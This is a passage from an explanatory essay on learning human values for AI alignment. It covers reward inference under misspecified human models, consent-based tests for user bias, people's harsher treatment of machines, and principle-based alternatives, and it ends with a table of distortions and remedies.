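Misjudging which options a person had can be just as harmful. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot's estimate shifts strongly toward the opposite of what the person wants. Some of these mistakes do less damage than others, so designers who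 are unsure which options a person had may be able to choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result is a proof that a tiny error in the model of human behavior can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the example behind this proof is contrived, because the person's behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

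The optimistic result requires people's choices to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of behavior

where c is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. The researchers measure the error in the model by how far its predicted probabilities are from people's real ones. If a developer halves that error, the limit on the squared reward error also halves. Simulated biases and data from people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, were consistent with this result.

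The machine penalty in the prisoner's dilemma looks like one of these well-behaved cases, since a 7-point change in behavior shifts the inferred reward by only 0.28. But even an error that small reversed the preference for cooperating.

### Testing users directly

If passive observation can't distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one, a system could intervene to make them act differently. Biechy and colleagues studied such a test for confirmation bias. The observer secretly makes one of the simulated user's options fail every time. An unbiased user soon gives up on it. A biased user who is confident in the option discounts its failures and keeps choosing it.

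The researchers measured how much the two kinds of users differed in behavior, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a score of 0.9, an observer could classify 95% of users correctly if half of them were biased.

| | User must keep choosing the option | User chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to reach a score of 0.9 | 16 | 27 |
| Forced failures for an unbiased user | 16.1 | 9.6 |

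In another simulation, undetected bias also led the biased user to choose inferior options and lose 17 times as much over 1,000 rounds as the unbiased user. But the test can't detect the bias of a user who overlooks some successes and never mistakes a failure for a success, because that user sees forced failures the same way an unbiased user does.

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using the test on real users. They consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive, and say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They want tests run only with consent, when little is at stake, and with evidence that users can check themselves. A test can detect a bias but doesn't correct it. It can also label unbiased people as biased, since someone who keeps using a tool after several failures may correctly believe that it usually works.

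Tests for the machine penalty could be much gentler and need no fabricated failures. A shop could send one message to a random half of its customers, truthfully telling them who loses money when they bargain hard with its AI agent. If those customers became more generous, the other half's low offers would look more like a lapse. If they didn't, customers may stand by their low offers.

Passing a bot off as a person would also measure the penalty, but it would deceive customers. Klockmann and colleagues note that the European Union's 2021 proposal for AI regulation required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

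Even a truthful message can manipulate people. A company that profits from generous customers could try dozens of true statements, keep the one that raises offers most, and claim to have discovered what its customers really value. One safeguard would be to have someone with no stake in the outcome write the message, and to choose it before seeing any results.

### Principles and considered judgments

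All of these corrections still learn from people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. In the paper's view, a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by their values. People also can't always trade their values off against one another, so no single score represents them. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with norms that suit its role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system could agree to.

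On this view, a tutoring system should do what a good tutor does, even if students would give more hearts to a system that did their homework. The machine penalty would also matter less, because developers would not derive the norms from how people treat bots. Klockmann and colleagues similarly favor explicit ethical guidelines over simply aggregating people's choices, though they also ask how citizens could help shape such machines without again feeling that nobody in particular is responsible.

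A developer can write down principles and have raters, or another AI model, judge answers against them. This requires principles that are clear enough to apply, and often they are not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that raters have a lot of discretion in interpreting principles and often reach different judgments. For example, "Be fair to everyone affected" doesn't specify how much a customer owes to the owner of a machine. A rater or model still has to decide, and a model may have learned about fairness from the same distorted data.

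A developer could instead ask people for considered judgments. Participants would learn who gains and loses, hear arguments on several sides, discuss them and then say how the system should behave. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether their judgments last. This method would work best for correcting lapses, since people who wrongly believed that nobody received a machine's money would learn that somebody did.

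The main objection is that people can state ideals without having to live by them. Klockmann and colleagues cite studies in which people favored self-driving cars that minimize total harm, but not if they would be the driver, and others in which people supported socially useful projects as long as the burden fell on someone else. Stated views can also depend on who is asking. Goergen and colleagues' participants described themselves as more analytical to an AI than to a person, so a chatbot that interviews people about their values may introduce a new distortion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the judgments used in RLHF to survey answers, which depend on the survey's design.

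But people don't always abandon their ideals when money is involved. Klockmann and colleagues' dictators were about as generous when training an algorithm for their own pair as for strangers, and Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up small sums to teach an AI to be fair. A developer could test a rule in a similar way, by asking people to endorse it and then making some of them pay for it. A rule that people support only when it costs them nothing is weak evidence of what they value. If they still supported it when they had to pay, that would show they meant their endorsement, though not that the rule is right.

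The table matches each distortion to the remedy with the best case so far.

| Distortion | Remedy | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think no person is affected | Name the person | Money games | People miss the message or stop caring |
| People still treat a machine worse when a person benefits | Record partner type and calibrate on choices between people | Calculations from game data | The penalty varies by country, task and person |
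| People feel little responsibility for the system | Train a separate model on each person's choices | Inferred from one small experiment | Combining the models may bring the problem back |
| People misreport to influence the system | Strategyproof methods, or designs that reward natural behavior | Mostly theory and simulations | People may have other motives |
| Hostile users mislabel answers | Filter both users and labels | Tests with simulated trolls | Disguised abuse gets through |
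| People teach by demonstration | Read the demonstration literally | One proof and data from 60 people | Some of the lesson is lost |
| People use praise as a message | Treat it as a comment, not as a reward to maximize | Experiments with virtual dogs | The comment may be hard to interpret |
| The data leave out something that divides raters | Predict a range of scores | Tests on one dataset | A bias that everyone shares stays hidden |
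| People ignore evidence against their beliefs | Active tests, with consent | Simulations | Tests are disruptive and miss some biases |
| People would reject their own choices on reflection | Written principles and considered judgments | Mostly argument | Principles are vague and ideals are cheap |
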